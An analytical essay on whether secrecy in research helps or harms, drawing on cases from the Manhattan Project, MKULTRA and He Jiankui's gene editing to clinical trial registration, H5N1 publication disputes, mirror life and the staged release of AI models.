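A confidential body can go wrong in much the same way as a secret laboratory. Sagar argues that giving secrets to legislators or judges moves the danger of abuse from one group to another. Members of a secret committee who suspect wrongdoing can't tell the voters, as members of an ordinary committee could, because there would then be little point in trusting the committee with secrets. A majority from the governing party may collude with the government, and a majority from the opposition may leak or conceal information for political advantage. Citizens can't judge whether the committee is doing its job without the secret information.

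Sagar seems too pessimistic about what citizens can judge. They can know who appoints the overseers, whether they come from rival parties, and how often they refuse permission. If an agency has reviewed hundreds of risky experiments and never changed one, people have reason to be suspicious even if they can't read its files.

Another institution can also overrule the people who keep secrets. Mokrosinska describes a case in which Serbia's information commissioner ordered the country's intelligence agency to release documents that a Belgrade organisation had requested. The agency refused, and in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the agency's "obstinate reluctance" to obey had violated the right to receive information.

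Sagar concludes that democracies often depend on leaks to discover abuse. But leaks of dangerous methods are subject to the unilateralist's curse. If 100 employees know how to make a lethal virus, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to publish the method, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. A better system would let a worried employee or overseer take the matter to a second authorised body, such as a court, without making it public.

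### Overseers who depend on the overseen

Overseers usually depend on the people who run a project to tell them about it. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee did not learn that the president had authorised wiretapping without warrants until the press reported it. "What do I know?" Senator Ron Wyden joked in 2006. "I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." American judges could review classified documents themselves, but according to Sagar they rarely overruled officials who predicted that disclosure would harm national security.

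A company can also give its regulator a reassuring summary of worrying evidence. Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004 after finding that it increased heart attacks and strokes. Jasanoff recounts that Merck's research director wrote in a 2000 email that the drug's cardiovascular effects "are clearly there", although the company later called this an unchecked first impression. A regulator that relied on the company's conclusions could not have weighed that impression for itself.

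Even honest builders may fail to report something important because they have stopped noticing it. Jasanoff describes how organisations come to treat small departures from the rules as normal. Signs that seals in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rocket could fail in cold weather went officially unnoticed before the shuttle exploded in 1986. If NASA had reported only what it considered abnormal, its overseers might have missed the problem too.

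Overseers need access to raw data, the power to inspect without warning, and enough expertise to notice what is missing. Many people with that expertise will have worked for the companies they inspect, or may hope to, so a government must pay overseers well enough to keep them and must limit how soon they can join those companies.

### When secrets end

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought later disclosure could hold secretive officials to account, because publishing a secret eventually becomes harmless while public scrutiny always remains useful. But Sagar points out that nobody can predict how long a secret will stay dangerous, and Bentham himself thought it was hardly possible to set a time limit on secrecy in defence and foreign affairs.

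The government that holds a secret usually also decides when it has become harmless, so officials with something to hide can delay its release. They can also destroy the evidence, as some did during the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales under President Reagan. Later presidents may protect them too. In 2001 President George W. Bush issued an order that let a sitting president withhold the papers of former presidents. Reagan's papers were about to become public, and historians expected them to contain information about the affair and about Bush's father, who had been Reagan's vice-president. President Obama revoked the order in 2009.

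A better rule would make secrets expire on a fixed date unless an independent body renewed them and gave its reasons. This could work well for war plans, which go out of date, but would work less well for instructions for making a lethal virus, which could become more dangerous as laboratory equipment gets cheaper. Some methods may never be safe to publish, but records of how people handled them usually contain much less that an attacker could use. A law could keep a method secret indefinitely and still require the agency to publish, within a few years, what the laboratory asked permission to do and how each overseer voted.

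## Does secrecy lead researchers into error and harm?

Kantrowitz and Douglas predict that researchers who hide their work from outsiders will make more mistakes and overlook more consequences. Many projects, both secret and open, have gone badly, so secrecy is to blame for a failure only if someone would probably have prevented it had they known about the work.

### The atomic bomb

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project from 1942, divided the work so that most people knew only what they needed for their own jobs. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of those at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what they were making.

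This division caused at least one dangerous mistake. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that a colleague from Los Alamos visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving large tanks of uranium solution. Officers there thought this was safe because the plant would never hold enough enriched uranium for a bomb. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount in solution can start a chain reaction and release deadly radiation. People elsewhere in the project already knew this, but secrecy had kept it from the officers. Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the physics, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

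Scientists inside Los Alamos could talk much more freely. J. Robert Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let them discuss the whole problem at a weekly meeting, and new arrivals learned in lectures that they were building a bomb. In 1944 the scientists found that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the planned gun-type design. Within months the laboratory had dropped that design for its plutonium bomb and reorganised around a different one. A secret project can therefore give up a favourite idea quickly, at least when the evidence is clear and the deadline is urgent.

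*Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter written for American officials who handle nuclear secrets, attributes the Manhattan Project's success partly to its staff. The project employed most of the leading nuclear physicists and chemists in the Allied countries, so information still reached the people best able to use it. A company that employs a small fraction of the experts in its field can't count on the same advantage. Even Groves acknowledged to a Senate committee in 1946 that scientists do better work when they know more about related fields, and that security had probably made some of his scientists less effective.

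The project's purpose was harder to question. Joseph Rotblat had joined because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. According to *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists*, he was shocked when Groves remarked that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he had doubted the German threat for some time but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut to the bomb. He resigned when he learned in late 1944 that they had given up on building one long before. German secrecy had therefore helped keep him working on the Allied bomb.

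Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) recounts that security officers had compiled a thick file accusing Joseph Rotblat of spying. He had orders not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving the Manhattan Project, so he let them believe he was worried about his wife in Poland. He was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, as Holdren wrote in *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*.

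The order to keep quiet kept Rotblat's colleagues from hearing an argument for leaving, but it probably didn't change how many of them left. Everyone at Los Alamos knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945, and they worked harder than ever. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat gave scientific curiosity as the most common reason his colleagues stayed. Many wanted to find out whether the bomb would work before they debated how to use it. This curiosity is an example of Douglas's technical sweetness, and secrecy accompanied it but didn't cause it.

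Los Alamos scientists did discuss the ethics of the bomb. The physicist Robert Wilson called a meeting about its effect on civilisation, against Oppenheimer's advice. Oppenheimer came anyway and argued that they should finish the weapon so that the world would know about it before countries set up the United Nations. Wilson found this convincing at the time, so free discussion among insiders made it easier for him to carry on. He later regretted that he hadn't left when Germany surrendered.

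Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, whose main work was already finished, objected more. In June 1945 a committee led by James Franck, a Nobel laureate, warned in a report that the United States would lose the world's trust and start an arms race if it used the bomb on Japan without warning. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington and left it for the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, who may never have read it. A few days later a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, told the government it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

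In July Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the government to start the project, drafted a petition to President Truman that 70 Chicago scientists signed. It asked him not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Oppenheimer discouraged colleagues from circulating it at Los Alamos. Szilard sent it through official channels, and Groves held it until 1 August, when Truman was still abroad. Truman apparently never saw it. After the war the Army classified the petition and refused to let Szilard publish it.

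Secrecy caused the petition to fail as a petition. Szilard couldn't take it to a newspaper or a member of Congress, so the man whose project it criticised controlled its delivery. It is much less clear that secrecy caused the bombing. The government's advisers had considered a demonstration and rejected it. American newspapers had reported the firebombing of Tokyo in March, which killed perhaps 100,000 people, without provoking much protest. In a Gallup poll that August, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic attacks. A public debate beforehand might well have led to the same decision, although citizens would at least have had a part in it.

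### Why an overseer might not look

Truman could have learned about the bomb much earlier. In 1943, as a senator investigating waste in war spending, he asked about a huge plant being built at Hanford, Washington, to produce plutonium. Stimson asked him to stop, and he agreed. He didn't get a full briefing until almost two weeks after he became president.

Truman held back because he trusted Stimson and the country was at war. In *Secret Innovation* (*International Organization*, 2024), Joseph and Poznansky offer a less flattering reason why overseers may fail to restrain secret researchers. In their mathematical model, a researcher and her manager both benefit if a new idea works. Whoever authorises a controversial step takes most of the blame for it, and the other takes a smaller share. The researcher needs her manager's approval to start even a pilot study in an open organisation, but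 not in a secret one.

For example, suppose a pilot study has a 40% chance of success, and success is worth 10 points to each of them. Whoever authorises the pilot loses 3 points in blame, and whoever authorises the finished product loses 4. The person who didn't authorise a step loses a quarter as many points for it.

The manager refuses to approve the pilot openly because he would expect 0.4 × (10 − 4) − 3 = −0.6 points. The researcher runs it in secret because she can expect 0.4 × (10 − 1) − 3 = 0.6 points, since he will take most of the blame for the product if the pilot works. His expected gain from the secret pilot is 0.4 × (10 − 4) − 0.75 = 1.65 points.

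Now suppose the manager could find out exactly what she is doing, without effort or expense. He would then have to stop the pilot, which gives him nothing, or take responsibility for it, which gives him −0.6, so he does better by not looking. This is surprising because economists usually assume that managers fail to supervise people when supervision is difficult or expensive. Here it is neither, and the two of them want the same things.

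The example also suggests a legal remedy, which is to blame an ignorant manager as much as one who approved the work. A secret pilot would then be worth −0.6 points to him, so he would do better to look and stop it. The researcher would bear 3 points of blame for a pilot she couldn't finish, so she wouldn't begin. Joseph and Poznansky point out that a legislature might still prefer to forgive ignorance because it wants the inventions or fears that closer supervision would lead to leaks. An overseer who gains nothing from the project's success has much less reason than the manager to stay ignorant.

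### MKULTRA and CORONA

Joseph and Poznansky test their theory on two American projects from the early Cold War. In 1953 Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), authorised the chemist Sidney Gottlieb to run MKULTRA, a search for methods of mind control. American officials feared that the Soviet Union and China had already mastered such methods. Dulles set aside $300,000 for the work and exempted it from normal financial controls.

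Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge, including some whom sex workers had lured to a CIA safe house in San Francisco. Frank Olson, a civilian employee of the Army, died in a fall from a hotel window in the weeks after the team secretly drugged him. Dulles wrote Gottlieb a letter criticising his judgment, but the investigators did not audit the rest of MKULTRA, and the experiments continued for years. Gottlieb concluded after about a decade that the drugs' effects were too unpredictable to be useful.

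Secrecy was a cause of these abuses, because people can't refuse to take part in an experiment they don't know about. Colleagues excluded one senior CIA official from the project's reviews. He strongly opposed it once he found out, and a Senate committee thought he might have ended it in 1957 if he had known then. The evidence about the managers' motives is weaker. Gottlieb never explained why he kept the worst details from them, and he destroyed the files on the orders of Richard Helms, a later director. Joseph and Poznansky therefore have to infer much of the reasoning from what people did.

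Researchers can also abuse people without hiding it from their profession. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service watched about 400 black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, go without proper treatment for syphilis, even after penicillin became the standard cure. It published articles about them in medical journals throughout. This openness towards other doctors did not stop the study, which ended only after a newspaper reported it to the general public. Secrecy still did harm, because the researchers had deceived the men about their treatment.

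CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, succeeded in secret. It began as an Air Force project that was classified but known in detail to Congress and senior officials. Air Force Secretary Donald Quarles, who distrusted unproven technology and was under pressure to cut spending, forbade the team to build even a mock-up without his approval. Supporters then planned to cancel the satellite publicly and restart it covertly under the CIA. President Eisenhower apparently approved the new version in a note on the back of an envelope. In August 1960, after a long run of failures, a CORONA satellite returned film that covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier spy-plane flights combined.

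Joseph and Poznansky treat the Air Force's refusal as evidence of what would have happened without the CIA's secrecy. But the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 made American officials much keener on satellites before they approved CORONA, so the Air Force might have changed its mind too. CORONA still counts against any claim that secret research usually fails, and it may well be a case in which a secret organisation supported a good idea that a more open one had blocked.

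In both CORONA and MKULTRA, secrecy freed researchers from cautious managers. Whether that was good depended on whether the caution was justified. If CORONA had failed, the government would mainly have lost money, whereas MKULTRA put people at risk without their consent.

Secrecy about reconnaissance also kept evidence from voters. In the 1960 presidential election, John F. Kennedy's side claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Secret flights had produced evidence against this, but Kennedy's opponent, Vice-President Richard Nixon, couldn't reveal it. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* suggests that this may have affected the very close result.

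### The first gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had altered a gene called CCR5, hoping to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. They had little need for this protection because clinics could already wash the virus from a father's sperm. The edits did not match the natural variant that gives some people resistance, and nobody knew what other effects they might have.

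A Chinese court later found that He Jiankui and his colleagues had forged ethics documents, and his university said it had known nothing about the project. But he had confided in several American scientists. Stephen Quake, his former adviser at Stanford, heard about the plan in 2016 and urged him to get ethical approval. Matthew Porteus, also of Stanford, heard about it in February 2018 and has said that he firmly told He Jiankui not to go ahead. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He Jiankui's company, learned of the pregnancy that April. Mello replied that the experiment was risking the child's health, but added, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this."

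None of them alerted the authorities or the public. Stanford later concluded that its researchers had not taken part in He Jiankui's work and had raised serious concerns with him. They may have thought he would listen, or not known whom to tell. Mello had no power over the experiment, but his reply resembles that of the manager who prefers not to look.

He Jiankui therefore heard good objections from eminent scientists and ignored them. Secrecy mattered because it hid what he was doing from the people who could stop him. Chinese authorities suspended his work within days of the news breaking, and he later received a three-year prison sentence. A warning in February 2018 might have prevented the twins' pregnancy. One in April would have been too late for that but could still have prevented a second pregnancy, which led to the birth of another edited child. In this case secrecy looks like a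 cause of the harm, if officials would have acted on a private report as they did on a public scandal.

Criticism alone can stop a potentially dangerous experiment if the researcher is willing to listen. In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to put DNA from a virus with suspected links to cancer into a common gut bacterium. According to *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists*, another scientist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan and helped persuade him to halt it. Berg then called for a temporary moratorium on such research. Pollack had no authority over Berg, but he was able to object in time because he had heard about the experiment before it happened.

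He Jiankui eventually entered his experiment in a public registry of clinical trials, but he did so in November 2018, after the twins' birth.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Trial registries exist mainly to prevent a more ordinary kind of concealment. A trial of a heart drug might measure heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and many other things. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on each of 20 independent measures, it has a 40% chance of appearing to help on at least one. Researchers who haven't published a plan can present that measure as the one they cared about all along. Registration requires them to name their main measure publicly before they report the results.

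Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. The individual results in their tables add up to the same totals, and a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

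Kaplan and Irvin have some good evidence that registration contributed to the fall. Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one, so nearly half might have reported a success if researchers had been free to choose their main measure after seeing the results. Tougher comparisons don't explain the fall, because 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones compared the treatment with a placebo.

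The earlier trials often had easier targets, such as lowering blood pressure or slowing the narrowing of an artery, but the fall remains when those trials are excluded. Among trials whose main measure was death or an event such as a stroke, the tables show benefits in about 7 of 14 before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

The comparison is only suggestive. All of the later trials were registered before publication and none of the earlier ones were, so nobody can separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add much. The institute had also become more directly involved in running its trials. And 18 of the 25 registered trials first received funding before 2000, the year the registry opened to the public. Registration could still have limited how those researchers reported their results,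 but it can't have influenced their original designs. Kaplan and Irvin say their study does not show causation.

Other studies have mostly found much smaller differences between registered and unregistered trials. In *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*, Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017) examined 1,122 trials from across medicine, all published in a single month. About 52% of the registered trials had positive findings, compared with 61% of the unregistered ones, but after adjusting for other differences they found little evidence that registration mattered. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, which covered new cancer drugs, found that registered trials were just as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug.

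Some of the weak results may be due to registrations that came late or lacked detail. Most of the registered trials in Odutayo's sample had begun before researchers registered them, so the researchers might already have seen some data. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 16,000 statistical tests from economics experiments. It found no sign that registration alone reduced selective reporting, but there was less selective reporting when researchers had also filed a detailed plan for analysing the data. This suggests that announcing a study does little good unless researchers also disclose the choices they could otherwise change unseen.

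Disclosure rules may also stop companies from withholding the results of whole trials. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* covers trials of new heart and diabetes drugs before and after a 2007 American law that required more disclosure. Before the law, 95% of the positive trials were published, compared with 68% of the others. Afterwards, the figures were 97% and 100%. The second comparison includes only seven trials that weren't positive, so it is weak evidence.

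### Comparing like with like

A better test would compare open and closed projects that are as similar as possible in goal, budget, deadline and quality of staff. Medicine comes closest to this. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, compared trials that other researchers had already grouped because they tested similar treatments for the same condition. Trials not registered in advance tended to report larger benefits, with odds ratios about 19% more favourable to the treatment, but the margin of error included no difference.

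Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared psychiatric trials that tested exactly the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. Unpublished results explained an important part of the gap, and registering trials in advance seemed to reduce it.

Nobody has matched secret technology projects this closely, and historians can disagree even about a single case. In 1912 and 1913 the British navy chose a system for aiming its guns in secret. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* argues that this secrecy led the navy to choose an inferior system, and that the choice did it serious harm at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. The historian John Brooks has disputed that the rejected system was better. The disagreement would be easier to settle if two similar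 navies had faced the same choice, one openly and one in secret.

An agency could test whether secrecy leads to errors by giving the same problem to several teams and letting only some of them consult outsiders. It would have to decide in advance what counts as an error and have the same people check every team's work. This would be feasible for computer security or satellite design, but it would be a bad way to study dangerous viruses, where a single failure could kill people outside the experiment.

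Until someone does this, the evidence will consist mostly of secret projects that people know about. That evidence undercounts secret successes because governments keep useful methods hidden. CORONA itself stayed classified until 1995. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography, which now protects much of the internet. The agency didn't acknowledge this until 1997, after academics had reinvented it and received the credit.

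Secret failures are undercounted too, because the people responsible can hide or destroy the evidence. Much of what investigators know about MKULTRA comes from financial records that Gottlieb and Helms missed when they had the project's files destroyed. Dull failures may never come to light because nobody has a reason to look for them. Famous cases therefore can't show how often secret research goes wrong. Historians would get a fairer sample from old budgets, which list projects before anyone knows how they will turn out. These would still miss projects like MKULTRA that were exempt from normal accounting.

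## Does publishing dangerous findings help attackers more than defenders?

The case for secrecy also depends on the factual claim that publishing a dangerous finding helps people who would misuse it more than people who would protect against it. Most such findings help both groups. A paper about a flaw in hospital software shows criminals how to break in and the hospital what to fix. Which of them gains more depends on what each already knew and how quickly the hospital can fix the flaw.

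### What tips the balance

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains how to compare how much publishing a finding helps attackers and defenders. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the finding anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other, and whether they can use it. Publication most helps those who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. The benefit to defenders depends on whether they already knew about the danger, how many more people will work on a remedy, whether a good remedy exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

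Suppose ten gangs know about a software flaw and each will attack once. Publication raises the number of gangs to 100 but also prompts a fix that stops 95% of attacks, so successful attacks fall from ten to five. If people are slow to install the fix and it stops only 80% of attacks, they rise to 20 instead.

Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher deciding whether to publish should ask what decision she would want her whole field to make. They reject the excuse, which researchers often give, that publishing does no harm because someone else would soon publish the same thing. If ten laboratories all rely on that excuse, all ten will publish.

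Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. A finding that helps attackers slightly more than defenders may still be worth publishing if it cures a disease or if citizens need it to control the work.

### Software flaws and slower remedies

The case for publishing is strongest in computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on this because a flaw exists whether or not anyone announces it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes after allowing time for a fix.

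Publication attracts attackers. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş (2012) used records from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew about them. The attacks had gone on for about ten months on average before disclosure, and afterward their number rose by as much as 100,000 times. Secrecy had failed to protect the early victims, but publication exposed anyone who was slow to update.

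Fixes work only if people install them. In March 2017 Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had reportedly kept secret for years in order to exploit it. In April hackers published a tool stolen from the agency, and in May an attack based on it hit more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Computers with the update were safe from the attack. If the agency had told Microsoft earlier, more people would have had time to install the update.

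Remedies take longer when they involve physical objects or living things. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, since fixing the weakness meant physically replacing locks. Vaccines are slower still. Scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but testing and manufacturing it took most of the year, and there is still no vaccine for HIV.

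The release of the COVID-19 genome also shows that publication in biology can strongly favour defenders. The virus was already spreading, so its genome gave attackers little, while vaccine makers could not have started without it. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a dangerous virus that exists only in a laboratory.

### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

Physicists once tried to keep a discovery from Nazi Germany. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. Leo Szilard realised that if each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more uranium in a chain reaction, perhaps an explosive one. Enrico Fermi, who was working on fission at Columbia University in New York, said "Nuts!" to the idea of secrecy. But on 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group working on fission in Paris, that physicists might need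 to stop publishing on the subject.

In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs what happened next from letters and interviews. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing. German troops had just occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard's friends proposed a more detailed plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed to support the plan, and so did the American groups Szilard's circle approached.

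Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his team's findings. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would keep an agreement not to publish, and feared that rivals would publish first and make it harder for them to raise money. They also expected copies of the withheld papers to reach Germany. A misleading American news release had convinced them that part of the secret was already out.

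On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Physicists in both Germany and Britain soon alerted their governments, and Weart concludes that Szilard's effort had "failed disastrously". But George Thomson, one of the British physicists, later chaired the committee that reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The historian Alex Wellerstein calls the British conclusions the real turning point for the American programme (Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014). The French paper therefore alarmed both sides, but the Allies eventually made far more use of the warning.

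A second attempt in 1940 worked better. Szilard held back his own paper about reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one that pointed towards plutonium. Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement suggesting that graphite would work in a reactor. In June the *Physical Review* printed a revealing paper by two Berkeley scientists, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before publishing them. The committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest privately. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without a government order.

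The system also protected scientists' credit fairly well. Bernstein writes in *Secrets* that Glenn Seaborg's group submitted its discovery of plutonium to the *Physical Review* and that the details stayed unpublished until after the war. Seaborg shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

Historians disagree about how much this secrecy denied Germany. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) argues that Germany had better reasons to give up on graphite. German graphite was less pure than anything Fermi's team considered using, and the coke needed to make it was scarce. A German physicist had noticed the impurities by 1941, and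 the army knew about them when it ruled out carbon in 1942. If this is right, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's measurement that purer graphite might work, but they would still have had no practical way to make it.

Holding back Turner's paper probably gained little, because the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the army in July 1940 that a reactor could produce a new explosive element. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recounts that the censorship also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that the *Physical Review* was printing fewer papers on fission. They took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible and pressed Moscow harder to act.

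### The dispute over H5N1 flu

H5N1 is a bird flu that has killed many of the people known to have caught it but does not spread easily from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each submitted a paper on altered versions of the virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised the journals to publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains that only selected scientists would have received the full papers.

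The board changed its mind in March 2012, after both groups revised their papers. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's in full and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. Most members thought the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the work in the near future, partly because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the genetic changes could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that other countries might stop sharing information if the United States appeared to be hiding something useful.

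The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would be immediately useful to an attacker but less useful to defenders. They argued that existing surveillance could not spot a highly contagious strain before it spread, and that viruses in nature might not evolve as they had in the laboratory. Officials who focused on the published mutations could miss more important ones.

Both sides therefore accepted the same principle but disagreed about the facts. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because the board had also received a classified briefing and unpublished data about the virus's spread.

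The journals published both papers in 2012. That year, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compiled a list of worrying genetic changes for surveillance laboratories, so defenders used this kind of research. Nobody is publicly known to have misused the papers, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was safe. If they had created a 5% chance of an attack each year, there would have been a 49% chance of no attack in the 14 years since (0.95^14).

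The board also said officials should deal with such risks before an experiment begins, rather than when a paper is ready for publication. American policy has since moved in that direction. In July 2026 the White House approved a policy that, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes this as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or infect new species. The ferret studies would probably not qualify for federal money today.

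Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news feature, describes scientists' reactions to the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, worries that the policy's vague wording could make it too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease. The government suspended 40 projects in 2025, and all of them remain suspended. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The policy doesn't cover privately funded research, and regulating that would require a new law.

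A funding ban keeps dangerous findings from attackers more reliably than redaction does, because the research is never done and there is nothing to leak. But it also deprives defenders of those findings. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports experts' concern that the policy could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks.

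### A warning before anyone could build it

Mirror life, which nobody has yet made, would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life themselves, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape many of the defences that protect people, animals and plants from ordinary microbes. They thought making such bacteria was at least a decade away, and asked researchers not to try unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages on the risks.

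In this case the defenders were the scientists and funders who could decide not to create mirror bacteria, so they could act on the warning at once. The warning gave attackers little they could use, since even the world's best laboratories couldn't yet make a mirror bacterium. Some malicious people may have learned from it that mirror life was worth wanting, but scientists had already publicly discussed making it.

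Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where research should stop. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for mirror life, though Huxiu notes that no government has outlawed the work and that scientists disagree about banning it now. It is too early to say whether the warning has prevented anything, but it reached people before any company or laboratory had a finished product to defend, which is when Collingridge thought a technology was easiest to control.

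### GPT-2 and models anyone can download

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing text. The company held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It released larger versions in stages over the next nine months. Before the full version came out, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy, partly to show that withholding the model was futile. A team at the University of Washington released Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it.

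OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full GPT-2 model that November. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, so its release is better evidence about whether developers can control a model's spread than about how dangerous publication is. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, finds that staged release depends on researchers coordinating with each other. One company's delay achieves little if students can copy its model.

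Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI research will often be harder to defend against than attacks on software flaws, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. They mention criminals who used a computer-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. A company can't issue a patch that stops people from trusting a familiar voice, and software that checked for fakes might have to monitor everyone's calls.

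Evidence of misuse is now much better. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image generators adapted to produce fake pictures of particular individuals. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the variants targeted identifiable women. Those women had no effective defence, and the developers couldn't recall the original models. Some of the people who made the images could never have built an image generator themselves, and Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help such people most.

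The evidence about catastrophic misuse is more reassuring but dates quickly. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for anyone to download in August 2025, its researchers trained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold, and was at most slightly more capable in biology than other downloadable models. This is a sensible way to measure what a release adds, but models have improved greatly since then, so we can infer little from this result about the models people can download in late 2026.

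Developers can also remove some dangerous knowledge before they release a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of a model's training data. The model then resisted long attempts to teach it the missing material and lost little of its general ability. It could still use dangerous information supplied in a question, so filtering is only a partial defence.

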